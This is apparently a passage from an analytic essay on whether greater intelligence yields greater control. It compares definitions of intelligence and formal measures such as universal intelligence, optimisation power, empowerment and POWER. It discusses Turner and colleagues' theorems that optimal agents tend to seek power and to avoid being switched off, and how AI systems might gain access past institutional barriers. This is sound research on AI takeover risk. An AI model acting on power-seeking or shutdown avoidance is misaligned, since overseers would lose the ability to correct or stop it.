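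Finally, some definitions of intelligence involve control. One of Merriam-Webster's includes the ability to apply knowledge "to manipulate one's environment". The psychologist Robert Sternberg defines "successful intelligence" as skill in achieving whatever you want in life within your society, such as good grades or a career in basketball. Intelligence can also be seen as the ability to gain control over other forces, as a farmer does with oxen.

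### When the definition contains the answer

If we define intelligence as the ability to gain control over other forces, then "the most intelligent agent can gain the most control" is true by definition, and no observation could count against it. If a clever scientist lost a power struggle to a dull general, we would have to conclude that the general was more intelligent. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals creates nearly the same problem, because controlling one's surroundings is either one of the goals or a way to reach them.

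A circular claim is harmless if everyone remembers that it is circular, but an argument goes wrong when "intelligence" changes meaning partway through. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* says this happens in Bostrom's argument. Test results and coding skill are evidence that machines have more of the abilities psychologists group together as intelligence. They are evidence of future control only if agents with more of those abilities gain more control, which is the claim people disagree about.

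In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) recalls a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted that he had basically defined intelligence as power, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

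The example works against Patel's wording, but Legg and Hutter have an answer to it. Their definition averages over a wide range of environments, and a head of state's authority exists in only one of them. If we put Stalin in a thousand different situations, in nearly all of them nobody would have any reason to obey him. He might still do well, but without the Soviet state. The averaging therefore removes most of the power that an agent owes to its position.

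Some circularity remains, because on Legg and Hutter's definition more intelligent agents necessarily achieve more goals *on average across environments*. The definition leaves open whether they gain more control in the world as it is, starting from their actual position.

Other definitions in Legg and Hutter's collection separate intelligence from its results more sharply. John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called intelligence "the computational part" of the ability to achieve goals in the world. On this view, muscles, money and soldiers can contribute to that ability but are not part of intelligence. Pei Wang defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen explains that by adaptation Wang means the effort more than the outcome, so an intelligent system can make the best of what it has and still fail. In a survey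 that Chen cites, 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of the nine definitions in the survey.

Chen's own proposal combines the ability to predict the future accurately with the ability to benefit from the predictions. The "ability to benefit" has to mean only skill at choosing what to do, because including the means to do it would bring power back into the definition.

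### Power from authority and cooperation

Patel considers a narrower definition of intelligence as skill with abstract concepts and shape-rotation puzzles. The claim about control is then no longer true by definition, and he thinks it looks weak, because the most powerful people don't have the most of this skill and physicists don't run the world. He guesses that extreme power may correlate even less with this skill than with height.

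Patel argues instead that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because he has authority from a government that hundreds of millions of people regard as legitimate. Patel thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead us because they were designed to reward strategic reasoning and little else. He also distinguishes the power of individuals from that of groups. Richard Trevithick invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, but Britain had many people like him, and their work helped it build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, and doubts that a single AI will outthink everyone.

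Several readers replied that this gives too much weight to who becomes most powerful. One asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence matters a lot, but extreme power also depends on charisma, desire for power and tolerance of risk, so the most powerful person need not be the most intelligent.

A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that power depends equally on four independent traits, one of which is intelligence, and that each follows a bell curve. A person whose combined score is one in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations (SDs) above the mean. Her expected intelligence is half as far above the mean, about 2.4 SDs, or roughly one in 115. So we would expect the most powerful people to be clever but far from the cleverest, even though no trait in this model matters more than intelligence. We therefore can't tell from Patel's observation about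 physicists whether intelligence is a weak cause of power or one of several strong ones.

Most physicists have never tried to run a country, so their lack of political power may reflect a lack of desire rather than ability. Since a capability is what an agent would achieve *if it tried*, the fair comparison is between people of differing intelligence who all seek power. Even then, it isn't clear that the more intelligent would gain more of it. One commenter argued that ten more IQ points would have made Trump *less* successful, because he wins on instinct and would lose some of his appeal if he paused to think.

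Another reply is that power does come from cooperation, but that AI systems will be unusually good at it. People cooperate through slow speech and fragile trust, whereas copies of one AI system could share memories and perhaps goals. A long reply to Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum describes a scenario with thousands of nearly identical copies, which might differ only in their current task. It also argues that human power goes to whoever is best placed to direct other people, because no individual has all the skills that a large project needs. A physicist may understand nothing about politics, and a politician may not know what physics would let him do with his authority, but one AI system could in principle understand both.

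This reply seems right about coordination among the copies. But the authority in Patel's example is authority over other people, and even if a thousand copies trust each other completely, that doesn't make other people trust them. The copies also need computers and electricity, which somebody owns. If the copies together count as one agent, part of its success is due to its size, as with a large army. The strongest version of the reply is that copies that cooperate well could earn money and trust faster than people can. That is a prediction about intelligence gaining access to resources over time, and it could be wrong.

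### Technology, and what produces it

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power matters for AI's effects, rather than intelligence. They define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They would rather drop the word "intelligence" from the debate because they consider it poorly defined, especially between species. They think that humans are powerful because of technology. People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that modern humans are in a sense already superintelligent compared with people who had no technology.

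Narayanan and Kapoor divide the fear of AI into two steps. Greater capability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of human control. People who fear superintelligence usually doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they work on alignment, which means giving AI systems aims that are safe even if the systems become powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor think the first step can be prevented. They expect capabilities to keep growing and want to stop capable systems from acquiring dangerous amounts of power.

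This division is useful, and it avoids the circularity by giving capability and power separate names. The historical claim is less secure because it leaves open where the technology comes from.

Technology comes at least partly from thinking. Somebody had to work out how to smelt iron and how to make a steam engine safe. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that biology can't explain why modern people are so much more powerful than ancient ones, if biology hardly changed. But a factor that stays constant can still be a cause. Oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down and the house next door didn't, since both contained it, but neither would burn without it. Similarly, human brains may be necessary for technology even though they don't explain the difference between the Stone Age and now. To see how much they contribute, we would have to compare agents whose cognitive abilities differ.

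Technology also accumulates. If one society adds one useful invention a year for a thousand years, a second society that then starts from nothing needs a century to catch up, even if it is ten times as inventive. For most of that century, the second society is weaker despite being cleverer. It may catch up much sooner if it can read the first society's books. An agent's power at any moment therefore depends heavily on inherited knowledge, while its intelligence affects how fast it can add to that knowledge. Both sides of the argument can accept this, but they disagree about how much a very intelligent agent could add, and how quickly.

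In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor answer an objection from Scott Alexander, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario. Alexander argued that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible political forecasting, for example, so there is no reason to think people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they never meant human biology alone. They argue that human intelligence is special because people master tools, including AI, so better AI often improves human performance too. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than *people using AI*.

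Part of this is true almost automatically, because a person with an AI system can always copy its answer. The pair should therefore do at least as well as the system alone, unless the person slows it down or overrules it when it is right. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that in chess a human can hardly do better than defer to the machine. In a task like that, the person contributes no skill but may still have the authority to switch the machine off. How much power people keep depends on how much they add to the result and whether they can enforce a decision when they disagree with the machine. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that tasks like chess will be rare, and much of their case depends on that prediction.

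Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. The need for permission to run a drug trial is one example.

### Luuk's model

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, puts intelligence, knowledge and outside limits into a single formula. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, proposes that an agent's real-world impact is

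impact = IKC + KC + C.

*I* is intelligence, by which Luuk means skill at picking hypotheses that will pass a test. *K* is task-relevant knowledge that the agent can act on. *C* is control, by which Luuk means the actions the agent is both permitted and able to take. "Access" is a better word, since "control" usually means making outcomes match one's aims. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1 for a given domain, kind of goal, time limit and set of resources. At *I* = 1, more intelligence would make no real difference to performance. At *K* = 1, the agent knows enough to make full use of its access, and at *C* = 1 it has all the access that physics and institutions allow.

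Luuk derives the formula from four axioms:

- Knowledge limits what intelligence can do. Archimedes was brilliant, but he could not have discovered relativity without two thousand years of mathematics and measurements that came after him.
- Access limits what knowledge can do. An agent that can neither act nor communicate has no effect on the world, however much it knows.
- Access can have large effects without much understanding. Luuk's example is the leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state.
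- Procedures can replace intelligence. An agent with a good enough recipe, and permission to follow it, doesn't need to be clever.

The three terms of the formula correspond to three ways of having an impact: discovering something new and using it (IKC), applying known methods (KC), and simply using one's position (C). Take a brilliant prisoner and a dull autocrat, with invented scores:

| | I | K | C | IKC | KC | Impact |
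|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant prisoner | 1 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Dull autocrat | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.108 | 0.36 | about 1.37 |

The autocrat has more than ten times the impact, which sounds plausible. But the formula would rank access above intelligence whatever the facts were. An extra unit of intelligence adds *KC* to the total, which is at most 1, while an extra unit of access adds 1 + *K* + *IK*, which is at least 1. For the prisoner, the two rates are 0.04 and 2.6.

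We can also write the formula as *C*(1 + *K* + *IK*). If access is fixed, perfect knowledge and perfect intelligence together can at most triple an agent's impact. If knowledge is also fixed, going from no intelligence to superintelligence can raise impact by at most half. These limits come from giving each term the same weight, not from measurement.

Luuk acknowledges that the sum isn't a calibrated law, and says he chose a plain product as the simplest form that falls to zero without knowledge or access. Other formulas satisfy the same four axioms. One is 100*I*³*KC* + *KC* + *C*, which makes discovery far more valuable, mostly for very intelligent agents. Under this formula, the prisoner scores 4.09 and the autocrat about 2.23. The axioms don't determine which formula is closer to the truth, but they do rule out an agent that has an effect through intelligence alone, with no knowledge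 or access.

The formula also describes a single moment. Suppose the prisoner persuades a guard, escapes, and in a year builds enough influence to have a *C* of 0.5. His impact rises from 0.13 to 1.3, close to the autocrat's. In the formula, nearly all of the change comes from access, even though he gained that access by being clever. Luuk's scoring rules similarly count an AI system's hack into a database as an increase in access.

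Luuk deals with change over time separately, in a chain of steps by which a superintelligent agent might quickly cause a catastrophe. One step is turning knowledge into access, which he argues institutions can slow, for example by requiring several people to approve an action or by putting a physical key between the software and the machinery. He accepts that this step could be fast where everything is digital and no such barrier exists, and his simulations explore how much difference the barriers make. His case for restricting access therefore depends both on the formula and on how hard it is for an intelligent agent to gain access it didn't have at the start.

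### A claim that evidence could refute

That suggests it is better to ask how much control greater cognitive ability adds than whether intelligence or access matters more. Suppose agents start with the same knowledge, resources and access, differ only in cognitive ability, and all try to gain control, in the usual sense of making outcomes match their aims. The answer is how much more control the more able agents have after a stated time.

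We should hold the other factors constant only at the start, and count any knowledge, money or permission that the agents acquire along the way as a result. If we held access constant throughout, as we do when we use the formula to calculate the effect of a unit of intelligence, we would exclude the prisoner's escape, which is the kind of effect that believers in intelligence have in mind.

Researchers also have to measure cognitive ability beforehand, with a test that doesn't reward control. Luuk's definition of intelligence is well suited to this. Two systems get the same knowledge and computing budget, and each proposes a ranked list of hypotheses. An agreed procedure then accepts or rejects each hypothesis, with higher-ranked ones carrying more weight. Suppose each system proposes three hypotheses, weighted 3, 2 and 1. If a system's first and third hypotheses pass, it scores (3 + 1)/6,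 or about 0.67. If only its second passes, it scores 2/6, or about 0.33. The system with the higher average over many tasks is more intelligent in that domain. The score doesn't depend on how many people obey the system, so a link between a high score and later control would be an empirical finding.

One could run such a test with AI systems in a simulated economy. Two models of different ability each get the same documents, the same software and $10,000, and run competing businesses for a simulated year. If the stronger model usually ends up with more money, the experimenter can raise the weaker model's starting sum until the two finish level. If the weaker model needs $40,000 to do so, the difference in ability is worth $30,000 of starting money in this setting. The result would not carry over directly to politics or war, but it would put intelligence and wealth on a common scale without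 anyone having to choose a conversion rate between IQ points and dollars.

The same method gives a precise meaning to the claim that intelligence is the most extreme capability. As the gap in intelligence grows, the less intelligent side needs more money, strength or access to compensate. The claim is true in a given setting if the amount needed keeps growing past anything an opponent could have. It is false if the amount levels off, because a rich or well-placed opponent can then hold out against any intellect. The answer depends on the starting point, the opponents and the time allowed. An agent that starts with no access, not even a guard to talk to, gains nothing at any level of intelligence, and a one-minute deadline would make most differences in intelligence useless.

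## Mathematical measures of control and goal achievement

Researchers have proposed several formulas for how well an agent achieves goals or how much it could control. Four matter most for whether intelligence is the most extreme capability: universal intelligence, optimisation power, empowerment and POWER. All four apply to any kind of agent, so they avoid having to compare newtons with dollars. They differ in how much an agent's score depends on its mind rather than its position.

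### Universal intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* turns Legg and Hutter's definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into the formula

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.

- π is the agent, which the formula treats as a rule for choosing an action after any history of observations and rewards.
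- μ is one environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after each action.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the "reference machine".
- Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score.

One of Legg and Hutter's example environments is a playground slide. In cycle *k*, an agent at the bottom can rest, for a reward of 2^(−k−4), or climb, for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in cycle *k* + 1 and receives 2^(−k−1). An agent that considers only its next reward always rests, and collects 1/16 in total. An agent that looks two steps ahead climbs whenever it can, and collects 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. These totals are the two agents' values of V in this environment.

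There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ test questions about how to continue a sequence such as 2, 4, 6, 8 rely on the same principle. The expected answer is 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

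Suppose there were only three environments, and that a generalist and a chess program earned these invented rewards:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple game | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Harder game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Υ** | | | **0.091** | **0.017** |

The generalist scores much higher, although the chess program is perfect at chess. Legg and Hutter expect Deep Blue to score very low for this reason. They also suggest that people may not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in information from the senses.

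AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised, has the highest score of any agent. At every step, it considers all the computable environments that fit its experience so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that even AIXI scores less than 1, because the environments include a "hell" where the reward is zero whatever the agent does. No agent can score 0 either, because there is also a "heaven" where the reward is always as high as possible.

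Leike and Hutter also prove that ordinary programs can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score. Later rewards add less and less to the total, so a program can play AIXI's first few thousand or million moves from a stored table and then do anything. The table exists mathematically, but nobody has a method for filling it in.

AIXI has the best average, but it is not necessarily the best agent in any particular environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that an agent with built-in knowledge of Earth would do better than AIXI on Earth, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. This seriously limits Υ as a measure for forecasting control on Earth, because an agent could have a high Υ mostly by doing well in worlds that don't exist.

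#### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. If chess is built into the machine, a program for chess can be very short. Suppose that, of the games in the table above, chess had a complexity of 1 bit on a different machine and the other two had 4 and 6 bits. The generalist's score would rise to 0.145, but the chess program's would rise to 0.508, so the ranking would reverse.

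*Universal Intelligence* admits that rankings can change in this way. It responds that one machine can simulate another with a program of fixed length, so switching machines changes every K by at most a constant. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple.

Leike and Hutter show how much the choice of reference machine can matter. In their example, the machine gives 99.9% of the weight to a single environment, where the agent's first action determines whether it gets maximum reward or none forever. Every agent therefore scores above 0.999 or below 0.001. If the environment is chosen to punish the first action of an AIXI built for another machine, that AIXI scores near the bottom. They also prove that any computable policy, even "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some reference machine. They conclude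 that the measure is "entirely subjective".

The constant doesn't prevent this. Leike and Hutter also design a "dogmatic" machine, which makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy because it expects to go to hell if it deviates. AIXI keeps to the policy unless the policy's expected reward falls below some small number ε. Running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only about log₂(1/ε) extra bits, or 10 bits when ε is 0.001. In pure prediction, a bad choice of machine adds only a limited number of mistakes, since the predictor sees the right answer each time and can correct itself. But an agent that never tries an action never finds out that its expectation about that action was wrong. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) therefore says that AIXI can have no theorem like the one that limits mistakes in prediction.

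One reply is that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine. We could require that a short program on some standard machine can simulate it, but then we have to choose the standard machine. Hibbard (2008) proves that the measure needs some constraint on the machine to be unbiased. He also proves a "no free lunch" result for a simplified, finite version of the measure. In results of this kind, all agents tie if every possible environment counts equally, because for each environment that rewards a choice there is another that punishes it.

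So we need some weighting, and choosing one requires a judgment about which environments matter. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the emphasis on a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent does at least as well as another everywhere and better somewhere, so we can't avoid weights by looking for such an agent. For any two agents that behave differently, some environment reproduces their shared history until they diverge, then rewards the first and punishes the second.

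My chess example and the heaven-and-hell machine are deliberately extreme. Moderate choices of machine would probably give the same ranking for most large differences, such as that between a learning program and a random one, but they are unlikely to settle close comparisons. The definition is also hard to turn into a test, because no program can calculate the measure exactly (Legg and Veness, 2011, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*). Legg and Hutter suggested sampling random programs as test environments instead.

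### Optimisation power

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed a measure that starts from a single result. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and asks how small a target the agent hit:

OP = −log₂ *P*.

Here *P* is the probability that, without the agent, the outcome would have been at least as good as the one it achieved. If all outcomes are equally likely, *P* is the share of them that are at least as good. Each extra bit halves *P*, so 20 bits corresponds to a probability of about one in a million.

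Suppose an agent wants ten lamps, each either on or off, to form one particular pattern. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, and the agent cares only about how many lamps match the one it wants.

| Lamps right | Patterns at least as good | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 bits |
| 9 | 11 | 6.5 bits |
| 8 | 56 | 4.2 bits |
| 5 | 638 | 0.7 bits |

When nine lamps are right, the 11 patterns are the target and the ten patterns with one lamp wrong. The maximum is 10 bits, since no pattern is better than the target.

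The score depends on which outcomes we list. Suppose each lamp has a dimmer with 100 settings, and the agent wants certain lamps off and the rest at full brightness. There are now 100¹⁰ patterns, so a perfect result is worth 66 bits, although turning ten knobs all the way is hardly more difficult than pressing ten switches. A reader commenting on *Measuring Optimization Power* made the same objection about compressing the human genome. Letting the agent search among programs of up to 10 gigabytes instead of 1 changes the score but probably doesn't make the task harder.

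The number of bits also depends on what would have happened without the agent. If a timer already sets each lamp correctly with probability 0.9, all ten would be right about 35% of the time anyway, so a perfect pattern counts as only 1.5 bits.

A task can score many bits and still be easy. Another reader compared two tasks that each involve writing ten million binary digits. In the first, neighbouring digits must follow a fixed, trivial rule. In the second, the digits must make a pleasant song when played as an audio file. Only two strings satisfy the rule, so following it scores 9,999,999 bits, yet a few lines of code are enough. Far more strings make a pleasant song, so the song scores fewer bits, although it takes much more skill. Yudkowsky replied that the first task seems easy because people see the short program at once, and that how impressive a solution looks is more complicated than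 optimisation power.

An agent can also have a large effect with few bits of optimisation power. One reader imagined an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin will not land heads. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around the Sun to power a search for evidence that the coin somehow survived. This transforms the solar system, but the AI's optimisation power is less than 1 bit, because the coin would probably have landed tails half the time anyway. The measure captures how completely an agent achieves its goal, which may be very different from how much it changes the world.

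A single result's score also reflects luck. The lottery winner's one-in-14-million draw scores 23.7 bits, and when chance alone sets the ten lamps, the average score is still about 1.1 bits. One commenter on the essay proposed a sensible correction, which is to average the score over the outcomes the agent would tend to produce. A losing ticket scores 0 bits because every draw is at least as good as losing, so the lottery player's average is close to zero. Yudkowsky himself suggests judging plans by their expected results when the probabilities are known.

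The measure also requires knowing the agent's preferences. Any sequence of 30 coin tosses would score 30 bits if we decided afterwards that some mind had wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that a claim about an agent's goals is justified only if it predicts outcomes in advance.

#### Dividing by resources

An early comment on the essay said it was not yet clear what distinguished optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. He could then bring about many outcomes that Einstein couldn't, but nobody would call him more intelligent.

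Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Optimization* proposes measuring intelligence as optimisation power divided by the resources used. He calls evolution stupid by this standard, because human engineers use far less time and material to produce good designs. A commenter noted that if we ignore resources, the best method is usually exhaustive search. Suppose a bell rings when all ten lamps are right. An agent that tries patterns one by one needs about 512 tries on average, while one that deduces most of the pattern from a clue might need five. Both achieve 10 bits, but the first gets about 0.02 bits per try and the second gets 2.

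The same agents can rank differently depending on whether the divisor is tries, seconds, joules or dollars, and the measure doesn't specify which to use. A summary of Yudkowsky's follow-up essay, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), suggests another possible divisor, the amount of optimisation that went into the agent beforehand. That would include evolution's work on the human brain and engineers' work on a chess program, both hard to estimate.

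A reply to *Economic Definition of Intelligence* objects that efficiency matters only for intermediate goals. Saving resources is useful if the agent can spend them on something else it wants, but once all its goals are counted, nothing else is left. This seems right about the agent's own interests, though an observer can still use the ratio of achievement to resources to estimate how well the agent would do with different resources. For forecasting control, the relevant measure is total achievement, not divided by resources, because an inefficient agent with enormous resources can still gain control.

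### Empowerment

In 2005, the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, which measures how much an agent's actions could affect its later situation, whatever its goals. The formula is

𝓔 = max *I*(*A*; *S*).

*A* is a sequence of actions over some number of steps, and *S* is the state that follows (in the original version, the state as the agent's sensors register it). *I*(*A*; *S*) is the mutual information between them, which is the average number of bits someone would learn about the agent's actions by seeing only the later state. "Max" means choosing the mix of action sequences that makes this number largest. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication channel, such as a telephone line. Here the channel runs from the agent's actions, through the world, to the later state.

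In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent with working switches for all ten lamps can reach 1,024 patterns and has 10 bits of empowerment. If seven switches are broken, it can reach eight patterns and has 3 bits.

Noise reduces empowerment. Suppose each switch does what the agent intends with probability 0.9 and the opposite otherwise. Each lamp contributes about 0.53 bits, so ten contribute about 5.3 bits. If that probability is 0.5, the lamps are random whatever the agent does, and its empowerment is zero.

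A dull agent has as much empowerment as a brilliant one with the same body in the same place, because the measure assumes the best possible use of the available actions. It also treats every state as equally important. An official whose only choice is whether to launch nuclear missiles has 1 bit of empowerment, while a janitor with ten light switches has 10. The janitor does have more options, but a forecaster who cares about consequences would also need to account for how much each choice matters.

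Empowerment can't exceed the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states, or the logarithm of the number of action sequences available to the agent. An agent with four possible moves has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible five-step sequences, so its empowerment over five steps is at most 10 bits, even if the world is infinite.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, measure an agent's position by how well it could do across many possible goals. They write the result in capitals to distinguish it from power in the everyday sense. With some notation simplified,

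POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

- *s* is the agent's current state.
- R is a reward function, which assigns a reward to each state and so stands for a goal.
- V\*(*s*) is the most total reward that any policy could expect to collect from *s* onwards.
- γ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's patience: a reward one step later counts γ times as much.
- E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions.

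Subtracting R(*s*) removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose a very patient agent can move to any of *n* final states and stay there, and each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The agent picks the best state, so its POWER is the average of the highest of *n* such numbers, which is *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 1/2 for one option, 2/3 for two and 3/4 for three. With all ten lamp switches working, the agent has 1,024 options and a POWER of about 0.999. With only three working, it has eight options and a POWER of about 0.89. The seven extra switches add 7 bits of empowerment but only 0.11 to POWER, because an agent with eight random options is already likely to find a good one.

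If no reward exceeds 1, POWER can't exceed 1. It also depends on the distribution of goals, much as universal intelligence depends on the weights of environments. If every goal concerned only the first lamp, nine of the ten switches would be worthless.

#### Do agents tend to seek it?

Turner and colleagues prove that optimal policies tend to seek POWER under certain conditions. The world must be a finite Markov decision process, meaning it has a finite number of states and what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent must follow an optimal policy for its reward function. The world must also have a symmetry in which the options available after one action include a copy of those available after another, with the states relabelled.

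For example, suppose the left door leads to rooms A, B and C, and the right door leads only to room D. If we move a single prize from room to room, the left door is best in three cases out of four. In the theorem, "tend to" means that if we shuffle which states get which rewards, at least as many of the resulting versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller. Being switched off usually leaves an agent with one option and staying on leaves many, so for most goals an optimal agent would avoid being switched off.

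Seeking POWER can differ from doing well, so linking the two is not circular. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, yet the first is not more likely to be optimal. A road map with the same numbers illustrates this. The north road goes to a junction from which the agent can reach three villages, while the north-east road goes more directly to two of them. The extra village gives the north junction more POWER, but going through it is a detour if the agent's favourite village is one of the other two. If each village is equally likely to be the favourite and the agent prefers to arrive sooner, the north-east road is best two times out of three.

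Critics object mainly to applying the theorem to trained AI systems, which may not meet its conditions. Training rarely produces an optimal policy, and developers choose rewards for a purpose instead of shuffling them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality requirement and requires only that the decision-making procedure be "retargetable", meaning that changing a parameter, such as the goal, can redirect it towards different outcomes. Many procedures qualify, including any that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

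This deals with the first objection better than the second. Even a retargetable system has one actual goal, and counting possible goals doesn't show how likely training is to produce them. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the result to learned policies only "insofar as" they optimise the reward function on which they were trained. A system that learned to give polite answers because they earned rewards need not be aiming at rewards. Leading arguments for AI catastrophe, including Bostrom's, rely on the idea that power is useful for almost any final goal. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad disputes that such theorems can support the conclusions people draw from that idea.

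The objections are about whether a system would seek power, so POWER can still be a reasonable measure of a position even if no trained system tends to seek power.

### The prisoner and the autocrat

The brilliant prisoner and the dull autocrat show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose the ten lamps start in random states. The prisoner can reach only one switch and sets it correctly. The autocrat controls all ten but understands the goal poorly and sets eight correctly.

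| Measure | Prisoner | Autocrat | Maximum | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Higher, on any reasonable reference machine | Lower | AIXI's score, below 1 | Mind |
| Optimisation power | 1.4 bits on average | 4.2 bits | 10 bits | Mind, position and luck |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 10 bits | 10 bits | Position |
| POWER | 0.67 | 0.999 | 0.999 here, 1 in general | Position |

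The prisoner ranks first only on universal intelligence, which averages over environments, so being locked up in one of them barely lowers his score. His disadvantage in optimisation power can be much larger than the table shows. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described a vastly intelligent AI on a disk with sensors but no way to affect anything outside itself. That AI has no optimisation power, however good its plans are.

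We can learn more by combining measures than by choosing one. The autocrat's empowerment is 10 bits, but he achieves only 4.2, so perfect judgement would add 5.8. The prisoner already makes the best use of his single switch, so better judgement would add nothing, but nine more switches would raise his average from 1.4 bits to 10. The value of intelligence to an agent depends on the gap between what its position allows and what it already achieves.

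Over a longer period, positions themselves change. Suppose the prisoner's cell has a keypad with a million possible codes, one of which opens the door. Whether he is foolish or brilliant, empowerment counts the world outside as reachable if he has time to enter a code, because *some* sequence of actions leads there. POWER has the same feature, since it assumes an optimal policy for the world as it is, including the right code. But a prisoner who can work out the code from worn keys and the guard's habits will get out, while a foolish one will probably be stopped before he guesses it.

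Position measures describe which outcomes a perfect agent could reach, but not how many of those a real agent could find its way to, which depends on its intelligence. Intelligence is enormously valuable if a prisoner in a cell could reach almost any position in the world through brilliant planning, and much less valuable if most doors need a key that no prisoner can make. The formulas don't settle which is true, because someone has to supply a description of the world before they can be used.

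### Why the formulas don't imply unlimited intelligence

In a world with *N* distinguishable outcomes, empowerment is at most log₂ *N*. Optimisation power is at most −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability that one of the agent's favourite outcomes would have happened anyway. This limit equals log₂ *N* if all outcomes are equally likely and the agent has a single favourite. POWER can't exceed the highest possible reward, and universal intelligence stays below 1 even though it covers infinitely many environments.

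Once an agent always gets the best available outcome, more intelligence cannot improve its score. In the world of ten lamps, a careful child and a superintelligence both score 10 bits. Their scores would differ in a larger world, where the child would make mistakes that the superintelligence would avoid, but that world would also have a maximum score.

We can remove the cap by assuming an infinite set of outcomes. Suppose an agent wants the largest number possible, and that without the agent the number *n* would come up with probability 1/2ⁿ. A number of at least *n* would then come up with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, so an agent that reaches *n* scores *n* − 1 bits, which grows without limit as *n* increases. But the score is unbounded because we assumed that the world contains outcomes of every size and that the agent can reach them. If the largest reachable number is 50, no agent can score more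 than 49 bits.

Continuous quantities create a similar illusion. If a lamp's brightness can take any value in a range, the chance of hitting one exact value at random is zero, so an agent that hits it scores infinitely many bits. If brightness is measured only to a thousandth of its range, there are about a thousand distinguishable values, and hitting one scores about 10 bits.

The ratio of optimisation power to resources has no built-in maximum either. An agent that sets all ten lamps correctly doubles its score if it does so with half the energy, and it could keep doubling its score until it reached physical limits. These increases would reflect greater efficiency rather than greater control, since the agent would achieve the same result each time.

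The maximum may still be far away. Bits are a logarithmic measure, so a world with 1,000 lamps has a cap of 1,000 bits but about 10³⁰¹ patterns. An agent could improve on human performance for a very long time before it came near that limit. The cap also applies to strength, speed and wealth, so a limited range of outcomes is no evidence that intelligence is less extreme than they are. With ten switches, for example, a giant who could press them all at once would have the same 10 bits of empowerment as anyone else with time to press all ten.

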